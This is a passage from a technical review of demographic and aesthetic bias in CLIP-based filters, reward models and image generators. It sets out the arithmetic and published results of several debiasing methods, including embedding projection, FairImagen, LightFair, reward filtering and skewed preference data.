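Taylor and colleagues interpret these scores as an "imperial gaze" that ranks Western art, along with Japanese art that Westerners admire, above the rest. The predictor seems to give higher scores to flat pictures than to photographs of objects, a simpler explanation that the researchers also mention and that the table supports at least as well. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of all, even though it is the traditional foundation of the Western canon. Cultural bias may exist as well, but finding it would require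 comparing paintings only with other paintings.

Whatever the cause, a developer who filters at 6.5 would lose every object from several of these departments.

Realistic pictures scored highest among the 81,444 works in WikiArt, an online collection of mostly Western art from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Of the 10,733 realist works, 634 scored at least 6.5, compared with none of the 2,782 abstract expressionist works. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures scored that high, but 376 of the 384 by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted French street scenes, did. If WikiArt classes all 376 as cityscapes, they make up 70% of the high-scoring cityscapes, so the high scores for cityscapes may largely reflect a single style.

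Only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, compared with 693 of its 14,112 portraits. This fits poorly with another of the audit's conclusions, in which Taylor and colleagues connect the high PMI for women with the "male gaze", a term from art criticism for depicting women to please male viewers. For paintings, a preference for conventional portraits fits both the high PMI for women and the low scores for nudes better than a preference for sexualised women does, but photographs could follow a different pattern.

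### Where the predictor's taste came from

The predictor scores only the image embedding, so captions can distort the count of who passed the filter but not the scores. Any bias in the scores would therefore come from the encoder, the ratings used to train the scoring layer, or both.

Taylor and colleagues traced those ratings through code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted video. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone from three collections:

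| Collection | Images | Source of the images | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 | An English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | The site's members, about 210 ratings per image |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | An image generator | 294 AI enthusiasts, 1.2 ratings per image |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts, 1.48 ratings per image |

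Contest photographs make up 60% of the images, which could easily explain the preference for realism. Their scores also differ in meaning from the others, because members judged how good a photograph was for the theme of its contest. Photographs in contests on themes such as fear tended to receive lower scores. The predictor learned from these averages as if they measured how much people like a picture in general, so it may score gloomy images lower regardless of their quality.

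In the collection of generated images, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, the participants were mostly Western and their taste leaned towards fantasy and technology. Schuhmann chose the design of the predictor and the balance of the three collections partly by judging which results looked best.

This history makes the ratings a plausible source of the predictor's preferences but does not prove that they caused any particular one. A predictor also tends to give middling scores to images unlike anything in its training data, and a threshold of 6.5 excludes those images. African sculpture may have scored too low because photography contests include little of it, rather than because raters disliked it. To measure how much the encoder contributes, researchers could fit the same ratings to several encoders and then fit different ratings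 to the same encoder, but Taylor and colleagues did neither.

### When filtered data train the next model

Some filtering models are themselves trained on filtered data. OpenCLIP models, for example, learned from pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected. Image generators have a similar loop. An early version of Stable Diffusion made the pictures in the second of the predictor's collections, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images that the predictor had selected. Some researchers then use the predictor to grade generated images, sometimes by counting the share that score above 6.5, so a generator can score well by reproducing the preferences that shaped its training data.

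Whether bias grows with every turn of the loop depends on which data each new encoder filters. Let O be the ratio of men to women in the raw data and r the ratio of men's pass rate to women's. After one filter, the ratio of men to women is O × r, which in the face sample of Hong and colleagues is 1.421 × 1.153 = 1.64. Filtering the surviving data again multiplies the ratio by the second filter's r, so stacked filters compound if they favor the same group and partly cancel if they favor opposite groups. But if each new encoder filters the raw data, the ratio is O times that encoder's r, and it grows only if the new encoder's r is larger than the old one's.

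Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a loop of this second kind on the small version of CommonPool. They trained a CLIP model on all the data, used it to select the top 30%, trained a new model from scratch on that selection, and repeated this. The average score on 38 standard tasks rose from 13.5 to 14.6, then 15.4, then 15.6. Each model was thus a better filter than the one before it, though the gains shrank. The study did not measure pass rates by group, so it is unknown whether r also rose.

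The researchers warn that a model trained only on data it selected itself may settle on a narrow set of easy examples. Results from longer training support the concern about narrow data. When every model saw eight times as many examples, one trained only on the pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP scored 17.3, one trained on the full data scored 19.0, and one trained on a mixture of the full data and the chosen pairs scored 19.6.

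Mixing also changes the composition of the data much less than strict filtering does, because pairs that pass the filter count twice and rejected pairs still count once. With the pass rates that Hong and colleagues found, English captions would rise from 36% to about 40% of the data, compared with 57% under the strict filter. On this evidence, mixing is better for both accuracy and representation, though the experiments used small models and small datasets.

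### Do differently filtered data produce different biases?

The most controlled comparison of finished models concerns a language filter. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained CLIP-style encoders on 10 billion image-text pairs, three times with English captions only and three times with captions from around the world, translated into English:

| Test | English captions only | Worldwide captions, translated |
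|---|---|---|
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Guessing the country of a photo from its embedding | 23.2% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet, a standard recognition test | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only encoders were 32.5 percentage points more accurate on household objects from the richest homes than on those from the poorest. With worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. The captions were all in English by the time of training, so the smaller gap must come largely from the added images and what their captions describe, not from processing other languages.

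The ImageNet row helps explain why developers keep using filters like this. ImageNet's images come mostly from a few Western countries, so a developer who tunes a filter on it will see removing images from other countries as an improvement.

Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after a similarity filter had removed about 60% of the data from both versions, and the worldwide data kept their advantage on household objects and landmarks. Their filter was trained on worldwide data, unlike OpenAI's CLIP, so it may have discarded less non-Western material. Because they filtered both versions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity filtering on bias. They also tested only recognition and did not examine stereotypes about gender or race.

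The damage seems partly reversible. When an English-only encoder switched to worldwide data for the last third of training, its accuracy on landmarks reached 49.2%, almost the same as with worldwide data throughout. An encoder trained on worldwide data for the first five sixths of its run and on English captions for the rest reached only 45.9%. The data a model sees last appear to matter most. If the same holds for generators, fine-tuning on images scoring above 6.5 is risky because it applies the strictest filter at the end of training.

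The evidence on social bias comes from models that differ in more than their filters. Ghate and colleagues found the highest bias scores in encoders trained on neural-network-filtered data, but they compared whole families of datasets. Girrbach and colleagues linked gender bias in CLIP to the captions and images of LAION-400M, but every pair in that dataset had already passed the similarity filter. Without labels for the rejected pairs, nobody can tell how much of the pattern the filter created. *DataComp* (2023) reports that a model trained on its filtered data misclassified 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. These errors cannot be attributed to the filter without the same test on a model trained on unfiltered data.

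Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained encoders on the whole of the small CommonPool and on the 30% that OpenAI's larger CLIP scored highest. Hong and colleagues audited the same filtering rule on the same collection, apart from links that no longer worked. Association tests on these encoders would show directly whether the measured change in the data leads to a measurable change in bias. A third set of encoders, trained on a random 30%, would separate the effect of the selection from the effect of having less data.

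## Experiments that remove attributes from embeddings

Embedding-level fixes aim to reduce bias in scores by changing the encoder or its vectors so that an unwanted attribute, such as perceived gender, has less influence on the cosine. In search and classification, where the cosine decides the output, most of these fixes reduce bias, usually by less than half. Results for image generators are more mixed. Some fixes changed who appears in the pictures, while others left the generator unable to follow a prompt that asked for a man or a woman.

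*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* provides the most direct test for reward models. In it, removing demographic directions from the reward features restored most of the diversity lost through tuning. None of the studies debiased an encoder before training a reward model on it.

### Orthogonal projection

The simplest fix, orthogonal projection, needs a direction in the embedding space that tracks the attribute, such as the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". If a is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the corrected version of an embedding x is

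x′ = x − (x · a) a

The dot product x · a measures how far x extends along the direction a. The subtraction removes that component, leaving a vector at a right angle to a.

Suppose again that an embedding has two numbers, the first representing perceived gender and the second everything else in the picture. Two photos have the embeddings (0.3, 0.954) and (−0.3, 0.954), and the prompt has (0.2, 0.98). The first photo scores 0.06 + 0.935 = 0.995 and the second −0.06 + 0.935 = 0.875. With a = (1, 0), projection turns both photo embeddings into (0, 0.954), so both photos score 0.935. Projecting only the prompt gives the same scores.

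Real embeddings seldom encode an attribute in a single number. If the example also includes a number that tracks makeup, the photos become (0.3, 0.2, 0.933) and (−0.3, −0.2, 0.933), and the prompt becomes (0.2, 0.1, 0.975). The scores then differ by 0.16, with 0.12 coming from the gender number and 0.04 from the makeup number. Removing the gender number still leaves a gap of 0.04.

Later training can bring the gap back to its original size. If a developer removes the gender number and then fine-tunes the encoder on the choices of people who like makeup, training may raise the makeup number in the prompt's embedding from 0.1 to 0.4. The gap is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, as large as before the fix, although the gender number is still zero. Preference training does produce changes of this kind. In face-editing tests by Mannering and colleagues, adding lipstick tended to lower the CLIP score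 but raise the PickScore. If the developer applies the projection only once, before training, the new weights can also make the gender number nonzero again.

### How many directions an attribute occupies

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, measured how much of an attribute survives projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from CLIP embeddings of FairFace portraits, removed what the classifier had relied on, trained a new classifier on the remainder, and repeated this. If the rows of a matrix U are the removed directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the corrected embedding is

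x′ = x (I − UᵀU)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the earlier formula applied to several directions at once. The table shows how well a fresh linear classifier could still predict each attribute after its own directions had gone:

| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
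| Random guessing | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Removing the single best direction for gender made almost no difference, so the makeup problem in the example is the normal case.

Removing many directions for one attribute can also lower accuracy on others. Removing ten race directions lowered gender accuracy from 94.7% to 68.3%. Removing ten age directions lowered it to 55.5%, a larger drop than removing ten gender directions caused. With five directions removed, accuracy on the other two attributes stayed within two percentage points of the original, and Zhao and colleagues used five in their later experiments.

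Zhao and colleagues developed the method as an alternative to SFID, which picks the numbers in an embedding that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral averages. Replacing 100 of the 512 numbers lowered the accuracy of gender prediction only from 94.7% to 94.0%. This weak effect is a better argument against SFID than their other objection, that it damages other attributes. They base that objection on the fact that 37 of the 100 numbers SFID picked for gender were also among the 100 it picked for race. The overlap was 31 for gender and age and 20 for age and race. But two random sets of 100 numbers would share 19.5 on average, so the overlap between age and race is no more than chance would produce.

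All these tests use linear classifiers, which suits cosine scorers fairly well because, for a given prompt, the dot product is a linear function of the image embedding. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, a projection that gives two groups the same average embedding therefore gives them the same average score for every prompt. The two groups' scores can still differ in spread, and a strict filter or an optimiser would then favour the more varied group. A language model that takes the embedding as input, as in many automated judges, may also recover the attribute from patterns that no linear classifier can detect.

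### Removing gender but keeping "doctor"

Projection can also remove too much. An earlier method, Orth-Proj, removes everything in the space spanned by prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor", according to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026). If these prompts had the embeddings (0.3, 0.954) and (−0.3, 0.954), they would span the whole plane, and removing it would delete "doctor" along with gender. Their difference, (0.6, 0), contains only gender. Lian and colleagues ask a language model for several wordings of each prompt, average the embeddings, and then remove only such differences.

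They also stop short of removing the attribute completely. Let p be the length of an embedding's attribute part and q the length of the rest, so that p² + q² = 1. The corrected embedding keeps an attribute part of length α, and the rest grows to bring the total length back to 1. The loss of content is one minus the cosine between the original and corrected embeddings:

V(α) = 1 − αp − q√(1 − α²)

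Removing nothing leaves α = p and V = 0. Removing everything gives α = 0 and V = 1 − q, the largest loss. The solution makes the remaining bias and the lost content the same fraction of their maximum values, so that α/p = V(α)/(1 − q). Solving for α gives

α = [E − q√(E² − p²)] / (E² + q²), with E = p + (1 − q)/p

For the photo at (0.3, 0.954), α is 0.116, so 39% of the attribute part remains. The formula leaves about 38% for any embedding with a small attribute part. In the two-number example, correcting only the photos would shrink the gap to 39% of its original size, and correcting the prompt as well would shrink it to 15%.

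Lian and colleagues found that correcting both sides works better, which fits this arithmetic. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, they measured gender imbalance in the search results with MaxSkew@1000. The skew was 0.203 for the original CLIP, 0.134 with corrected images, 0.133 with corrected text and 0.118 with both. Correcting both therefore reduced the skew by 42%, while the formula implies that the gap along the chosen direction shrinks by about 85%. Skew need not fall in proportion to the gap, but the difference suggests that much of the imbalance reaches the search results by other routes.

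However, correcting both encoders is not always best. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) tested a different method, which worked better on the text encoder of one CLIP model and on the image encoder of another that takes higher-resolution images. Applying the method to both encoders gave a skew between the results of applying it to each encoder alone.

Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the "utility guarantees" in their paper's title limit how far an embedding moves, not how much accuracy a search engine or classifier loses.

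### Accuracy costs in search and classification

Two other fixes require training. PromptArray, by Berg and colleagues, puts learned vectors in front of every text query and trains them so that a second network cannot predict a person's group from the similarity scores. DeAR trains a small network, called an adapter, to add a correction to each image embedding that makes the attribute harder to predict. CLIP-clip needs labelled data but no training, and drops the numbers in each embedding that are most closely tied to the attribute.

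Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. One task was to recognise the occupations of people in FACET, a set of photographs covering 52 occupations. The other was to find the right picture among 1,000 Flickr30K photographs from a caption without gendered words:

| Fix | Occupations recognised | Gap between groups, in points | Right picture ranked first | Skew in the top 100 |
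|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 11.6 | 58.9% | 0.172 |
| PromptArray | 52.0% | 10.6 | 58.9% | 0.150 |
| DeAR | 50.1% | 10.4 | 59.5% | 0.139 |
| CLIP-clip | 51.6% | 10.8 | 57.7% | 0.092 |
| SFID | 52.1% | 10.2 | 58.5% | 0.074 |
| Projection, five directions | 51.3% | 9.9 | 59.7% | 0.070 |

The published formula for the gap compares how often the model assigns each occupation to the two groups. That difference cannot average more than 3.8 points over 52 occupations, so the figures probably compare accuracy within each occupation instead.

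On this model, every fix reduced both kinds of bias and lowered performance by at most about two percentage points. The ranking of the fixes is much less certain, because the standard deviations (0.7 to 0.9 points for the gap and 0.06 to 0.11 for the skew) are larger than most of the differences between fixes. Results also changed with the encoder. On a version of CLIP with a different architecture, ResNet-50, PromptArray raised the skew from 0.188 to 0.203. On a third model, XVLM, PromptArray had no effect on the skew, and projection reduced the skew by only 21%.

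Lian and colleagues found much larger losses in search accuracy with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. On Flickr30K, the share of searches with the right picture in the top five fell from 91.0% to 87.2% with PromptArray, 86.8% with SFID and 84.4% with Orth-Proj, but only to 90.4% with their own method. On COCO, PromptArray lowered the share from 83.8% to 77.2% but reduced the skew across combinations of gender and skin tone only from 0.134 to 0.128. They suggest that methods trained on close-up faces do poorly on varied scenes.

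In both studies, the newly proposed method performs best or nearly best, so a comparison by researchers who aren't testing their own method is useful. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested SFID and FairerCLIP, which learns new versions of the embeddings that depend less on the attribute. When recognising wavy hair in celebrity photos, CLIP was 16.0 percentage points more accurate for one gender than for the other. FairerCLIP reduced the gap to 15.6 points, and SFID reduced it to 13.7.

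SFID lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap narrowed only because the higher accuracy fell more, from 83.4% to about 80.1%, while the lower fell from 67.4% to 66.4%. Across seven datasets, including medical images and birds on misleading backgrounds, SFID and FairerCLIP each narrowed the performance gap on four and widened it on three. In ethnicity classification on FairFace, SFID widened the gap between men and women from 0.3 to 2.4 points and lowered overall accuracy from 57.4% to 52.7%.

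Tan and colleagues conclude that neither fix significantly addresses the problem. That is fair for gaps in accuracy, but SFID did better on demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a given label, whether or not the label is correct. Parity rose from 81.3 to 93.2 out of 100 on the hair task and improved on five of the seven datasets. Demographic parity is the more relevant measure for a reward model, whose score should not depend on who is in the picture.

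A more resource-intensive approach is to change the encoder's training data. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin and Wang, 2024) introduced a data-balancing algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4). It reduces differences in how often each group appears, such as men outnumbering women overall, and weakens associations between groups and concepts, such as women appearing in most pictures of nurses. The second kind of balancing matters because a dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still lead an encoder to associate nurses with women.

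Balancing tended to improve classification but could harm retrieval. Both improved for SigLIP-B/16, a relative of CLIP trained on quality-filtered data. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with the right caption among the top five rose from 86% to 87%. Alabdulmohsin and Wang credit better data and architectures with reducing the harm to retrieval. But balancing has to happen during training, so applying it to a downloaded CLIP model requires further training.

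### Text embeddings that steer image generators

Search and classification test the embedding itself. An image generator adds a large network that turns the text embedding into a picture and has its own biases. Removing gender from a prompt embedding therefore does not guarantee equal numbers of men and women in the images, because the generator must still produce a person and may default to whatever was most common in its training data.

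Zhao and colleagues put several fixes into Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and made ten pictures for each of 83 occupations. For prompts about "a person", they recorded the share of pictures showing whichever gender was more common for that occupation. For prompts about "a man" or "a woman", they recorded how often the generator drew the wrong one:

| Fix | Share of the more common gender | Wrong gender when the prompt names one |
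|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 2.4% |
| Projection, five directions | 78.7% | 0.8% |
| SFID | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-clip | 82.1% | 2.1% |
| PromptArray | 82.8% | 42.5% |
| DeAR | 99.9% | 44.6% |

A balanced generator that chose each person's gender by tossing a coin would score about 62% in the middle column, since ten tosses seldom split evenly. Projection therefore moved the score only about a fifth of the way to 62%, and the other fixes moved it less or not at all.

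DeAR reduced bias in the embedding tests, but it made SDXL draw one gender nearly every time, possibly because DeAR was designed for image embeddings and SDXL works from text prompts. With PromptArray, more than two fifths of the pictures had the wrong gender. A good result in search therefore does not show that a fix is safe to use in a generator.

If projection had removed gender from the prompt embedding, SDXL should have made more mistakes when drawing "a man who works as a nurse", but it made fewer. Much of the information about gender must still have reached SDXL, which would also explain why the pictures for neutral prompts changed so little.

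Lian and colleagues ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 34 occupations and 100 pictures for each. Their measure of imbalance fell from 47.9 to 39.7 with their own method and to 39.6 with Orth-Proj. If every occupation were equally skewed, that would be a shift from an 84–16 split to about 78–22. For the five most skewed occupations, where people rather than a model labelled the pictures, the measure fell more, from 58.6 to 28.8 and 28.4 respectively.

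The pictures also matched their prompts less well. For prompts that named a gender, the average CLIP score dropped from 32.8 to 24.2 with the method of Lian and colleagues and to 19.7 with Orth-Proj. People checked the pictures for the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores and found that the original generator drew the requested gender 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the method of Lian and colleagues and 53.4% for Orth-Proj, which is near chance. Orth-Proj had equalised the pictures partly by making the word "male" or "female" ineffective.

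### Adding random variation in FairImagen

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, address the generator's defaults by adding random demographic variation after the projection. They start with a small set of prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and use these to find a matrix P that keeps the prompts' content but not the differences between groups:

minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖², subject to PᵀP = I

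Here Σ describes how the embeddings vary, and B contains the average embedding of each group. The first term favours directions that carry a lot of information, the second penalises directions that separate the groups, and λ sets the balance between them. The corrected embedding is PPᵀx.

The program then adds ε · δ · ν, where ν is the direction from the overall average to one group's average, δ is a strength sampled at random from those found in real prompts for that group, and ε sets the amount of noise. Without this step, the generator may draw people who look neutral rather than a mixture of men and women. More noise made the pictures more balanced but somewhat reduced their quality.

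The researchers tested FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 occupations and 12 pictures for each. With two groups, their fairness score is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is one group's share, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 if only one group appears:

| Method | Gender fairness | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Instruction to avoid gender bias | 0.292 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
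| SAL, removal of directions | 0.217 | 0.779 | 0.602 |
| TBIE, removal of directions | 0.350 | 0.782 | 0.567 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.549 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Prompts that name a gender for each picture | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

The rise from 0.167 to 0.560 corresponds to a change from roughly a 92–8 split to a 72–28 split. If the score is an average over occupations, a generator that chose between the two groups at random with equal probability would score about 0.77, so FairImagen covered about two thirds of the distance from 0.167 to that score. This change is much larger than the one Zhao and colleagues' projection produced in SDXL, although the generators and measures differ.

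The two methods in the table that only remove directions achieved much less than FairImagen, which suggests that much of FairImagen's gain comes from the random variation. FairImagen's lead over counterfactual data augmentation, which builds its correction from pairs of prompts with the gendered words swapped, is too small to matter. Race fairness rose from 0.193 to 0.389. Correcting gender and race together gave scores of 0.537 for gender and 0.320 for race.

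Naming a gender in the prompt for each picture, a fix made outside the embedding, still gave better balance and better images than FairImagen. Fu and colleagues point out that someone has to write those prompts, and that the prompts also produce women when the request is for "the Pope" or "the King of France". FairImagen mostly kept men in such cases. Its corrected embedding apparently still carries some gender information, which helps here but means the removal is incomplete.

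FairImagen does not depend on CLIP. When the researchers used other text encoders, T5 and OpenCLIP, gender fairness was 0.572 and 0.573.

### Retraining the text encoder in LightFair

In *LightFair*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the text encoder's weights instead of correcting each prompt. They found that the embeddings of prompts about a "CEO" were closer to pictures of men, and those of prompts about a "nurse" were closer to pictures of women. When they generated 500 pictures for each of 80 occupations with Stable Diffusion, the gender balance was more skewed for prompts with a larger difference between these two distances.

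Their method trains a small set of added weights in the text encoder with LoRA, a standard technique for cheap fine-tuning. The main part of the loss is the standard deviation of the distances from a neutral prompt to the average picture of each group:

ℓ = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² ]

where n is the number of groups, sᵢ the cosine distance to group i and s̄ the average distance. The loss is zero when the prompt is equally far from every group. Another term asks for prompts that name a group to match their pictures equally well, and a third keeps the neutral prompt close to the pictures overall.

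Han and colleagues also restrict the corrected encoder to the later steps of noise removal, which add the finer detail that, in their analysis, determines gender and similar attributes. The original encoder guides the early steps, which settle the picture's broad layout. This division helps to preserve image quality. In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion and four attributes, LightFair reduced bias in the pictures. On version 1.5 it gave better results than earlier methods with a quarter of the training effort and almost no extra time per picture.

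This is good evidence that changing only the encoder can change a finished generator. Han and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that the rest of the generator amplifies the encoder's bias. They compare differences between text embeddings with differences between image embeddings, but cosine similarities between texts and between images may not be on the same scale. Also, if most pictures generated for a neutral prompt show men, their average embedding must be close to the average for pictures of men, regardless of the text embedding.

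### Demographic directions in reward features

*Neutral Reward Filtering* applies projection to the reward model itself. The paper shows that the image features of CLIP-based reward models contain information about perceived race and gender. A linear classifier, trained once, finds the directions that carry this information, and the method removes them from each image's features before calculating its reward. The method needs demographic labels to train the classifier but not to tune the generator.

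They tested the filter while tuning SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with both DPO, which learns from pairs of images, and GRPO, which compares the rewards of several images made for the same prompt. The filter restored most of the racial and gender diversity that tuning without it had removed. Prompt fidelity held up, as did image quality measured by other reward models, so the filter did not restore diversity just by making the reward useless.

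The measure of diversity was entropy,

H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g

where p_g is the share of group g. Suppose tuning raises the share of men from 60% to 80%. Entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. Regaining four fifths of the loss would bring the share of men back to about 66%. Entropy ignores which group is which, so 60% men and 60% women count as equally diverse.

Restoring diversity means returning to the diversity the generator had before tuning. If a reward has the same distribution for every group, tuning on it leaves each group's share of the outputs unchanged. The video model that Cai and colleagues tuned drew men 90% of the time beforehand, and it would still do so after tuning with a perfectly neutral reward.

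Some of the remaining loss may come from correlated directions. Tuning favors any change that raises the reward, so it can exploit gender information that a linear classifier missed, or a preference for makeup or oval faces that also changes who appears. Part of the loss could equally be unrelated to the reward. The fine-detail baseline in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues showed that the apparent race of people in generated pictures can drift even under a reward with no learned information about people.

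The filter avoids the problem of later retraining because it is applied every time the reward model scores an image, and the generator cannot change the reward model's weights. It also works whether a bias came from CLIP or from the annotators. This helps developers, but it means the experiment cannot show how much of the bias the reward model inherited from its encoder.

### Fixing the encoder before reward training

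FairImagen, LightFair and *Neutral Reward Filtering* each applied an embedding-level fix that carried through to generated images, and each fix was active while the finished system ran. None of them tested whether a corrected encoder stays corrected when developers build another model from it.

The closest evidence comes from language models and question answering, where studies disagree on whether a reduction in bias survives further training. The convergence that Ramos and colleagues found among adapted CLIP models could also undo a fix. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* tests its corrected image encoder inside large vision-language models, but not in reward models.

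A direct experiment would be to train three reward models on the same preference data, such as Pick-a-Pic. The first would start from the original CLIP and the second from a debiased CLIP. The third would also start from the original CLIP, but the attribute would be projected out after preference training. Comparing the first two would show how much bias the reward model inherits, and comparing the last two would show how much preference training restores. Reward models of this type train in under an hour on a few processors, so the experiment would require little compute.

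Correcting the encoder before training would probably work better for some biases than for others. Maximising plain CLIP's score turned more images of women into images of men than maximising HPSv2's did, and a corrected encoder might reduce that kind of bias. HPSv2.0 also favoured pictures of men in a test where CLIP showed no such preference, so a correction made before training would have had almost nothing to remove.

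## Experiments that correct the score, the preference data or the generator

Developers can also correct a later stage instead of the encoder. Adjusting the scores of finished images removed most of the link between score and attractiveness. Skewed preference data and a direct reward for balance both changed who appeared in generated images, though neither produced an even split for every prompt. All these methods need labels for the attribute being corrected, and developers who change the generator's output must also decide who should appear in it.

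### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues hold that a preference score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. They leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its output:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score and A the attractiveness that their DINOv3 classifier predicts for the face. They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

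The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. The researchers set λ to eight times the variance of the original scores.

They generated 10,000 images with each of five generators, from prompts that described a face without mentioning attractiveness. For each generator, they fitted the adjustment on 1,000 images and tested it on the other 9,000. With HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The averages over the five generators were similar for all four reward models:

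| Scorer | Average correlation before | Average correlation after | Largest correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The choice of λ explains most of the remaining correlation between attractiveness and scores. If both follow bell curves and the first term is an average over images, the loss is smallest when the adjustment removes about 80% of the trend. A larger λ would remove more. The adjustment changes the scores little, since a fall in the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 implies that the corrected scores still correlate at 0.97 with the originals. But a linear adjustment can remove only a linear trend, so it leaves any difference in how much the scores vary.

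Fitting the adjustment separately for each generator limits its use for leaderboards. Adding a constant to every score does not change the mutual information, so the first term alone determines β₁, and that term is smallest when the average correction is zero. Each generator therefore keeps almost the same average score as before, even if its faces are much more attractive than those from other generators. Correcting a ranking would require using the same β₀ and β₁ for all generators.

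Mannering and colleagues tested the corrected score only on finished images. Using it to train or guide a generator would be a harder test, because the reward would then include the attractiveness classifier, and an optimiser could exploit the classifier's errors without visibly changing the face.

The correction might also be too weak. When the researchers optimised PixArt-α images of "an unattractive face" for HPSv2.1, the score rose by 0.064 and attractiveness by 0.72. To cancel the gain in score, the correction would have to subtract about 0.09 per unit of attractiveness, and a slope fitted to finished images may not be that steep.

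Mannering and colleagues call the correction a partial remedy, because it inherits the classifier's biases and leaves the preference data unchanged. They put more trust in changing the instructions to annotators, since asking about image quality instead of taste reduced the bias in their user study. They also point to ImageReward's procedure, in which annotators describe each image and rate it numerically before ranking. This may make annotators look more carefully, but nobody has tested whether it reduces the preference for attractive faces.

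### Preference data skewed on purpose

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai and colleagues built two preference datasets with known gender biases. For each of 42 actions and seven ethnic groups, they paired each of 100 pictures of men with each of 100 pictures of women, giving 2.94 million pairs. The captions did not mention gender. They labeled the man's picture as preferred in all of these pairs in one dataset, and the woman's in the other. Both datasets also included 537,660 pairs of images without faces from HPDv2.

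The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on each dataset and used the two reward models to tune the same video generator as before:

| Reward used for tuning | Reward model's gender gap | B in the videos | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | | 0.80 | 90% |
| Man-preferring | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Woman-preferring | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The two reward models started from the same encoder and trained on the same pictures, so the difference between 98% and 65% must come from the labels. This is strong evidence that preference data alone can determine the direction of a bias. The experiment does not show how much bias ordinary preference data would cause, because no real group of annotators is this one-sided.

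The woman-preferring model has several weaknesses as a correction. HPSv2.1, which was not designed for this purpose, reduced the share of men further, to 61%. The labels for pictures of people depended only on gender, so the model could not learn from them which of two pictures of women is better. A developer would still need another reward for quality.

The effect also varied by ethnicity and action. After tuning with the woman-preferring model, men made up 55% of the people in videos of East Asian people and 70% in videos of Black people. Baking, sleeping and sweeping were among the actions that shifted towards women. The overall average could therefore be even while the videos still mostly showed men exercising and women sweeping.

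### What a neutral reward does to a skewed generator

Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model. They argue that because the video generator already depicted mostly men, a neutral reward would reinforce the imbalance instead of correcting it.

Under the exponential-weighting rule, a neutral reward leaves the skew in place, as with Neutral Reward Filtering, but does not increase it, so the rule supports only half of this argument.

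If the generator draws men better than women, a reward for image quality would favour its pictures of men, even if it scored matched pictures of men and women equally. Training on that reward could then reinforce the generator's bias.

Correcting the skew requires a reward that favours women. If every picture of a woman scores Δ higher than every picture of a man, tuning divides the ratio of men to women by exp(Δ/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original generator. Changing a 9:1 ratio to an even split therefore requires a Δ of β ln 9, or about 2.2β. The woman-preferring model divided the ratio by 4.9, which corresponds to a Δ of about 1.6β. This comparison is approximate because the formula describes the end point of training with a penalty, whereas the experiment tuned the video model for a limited number of steps.

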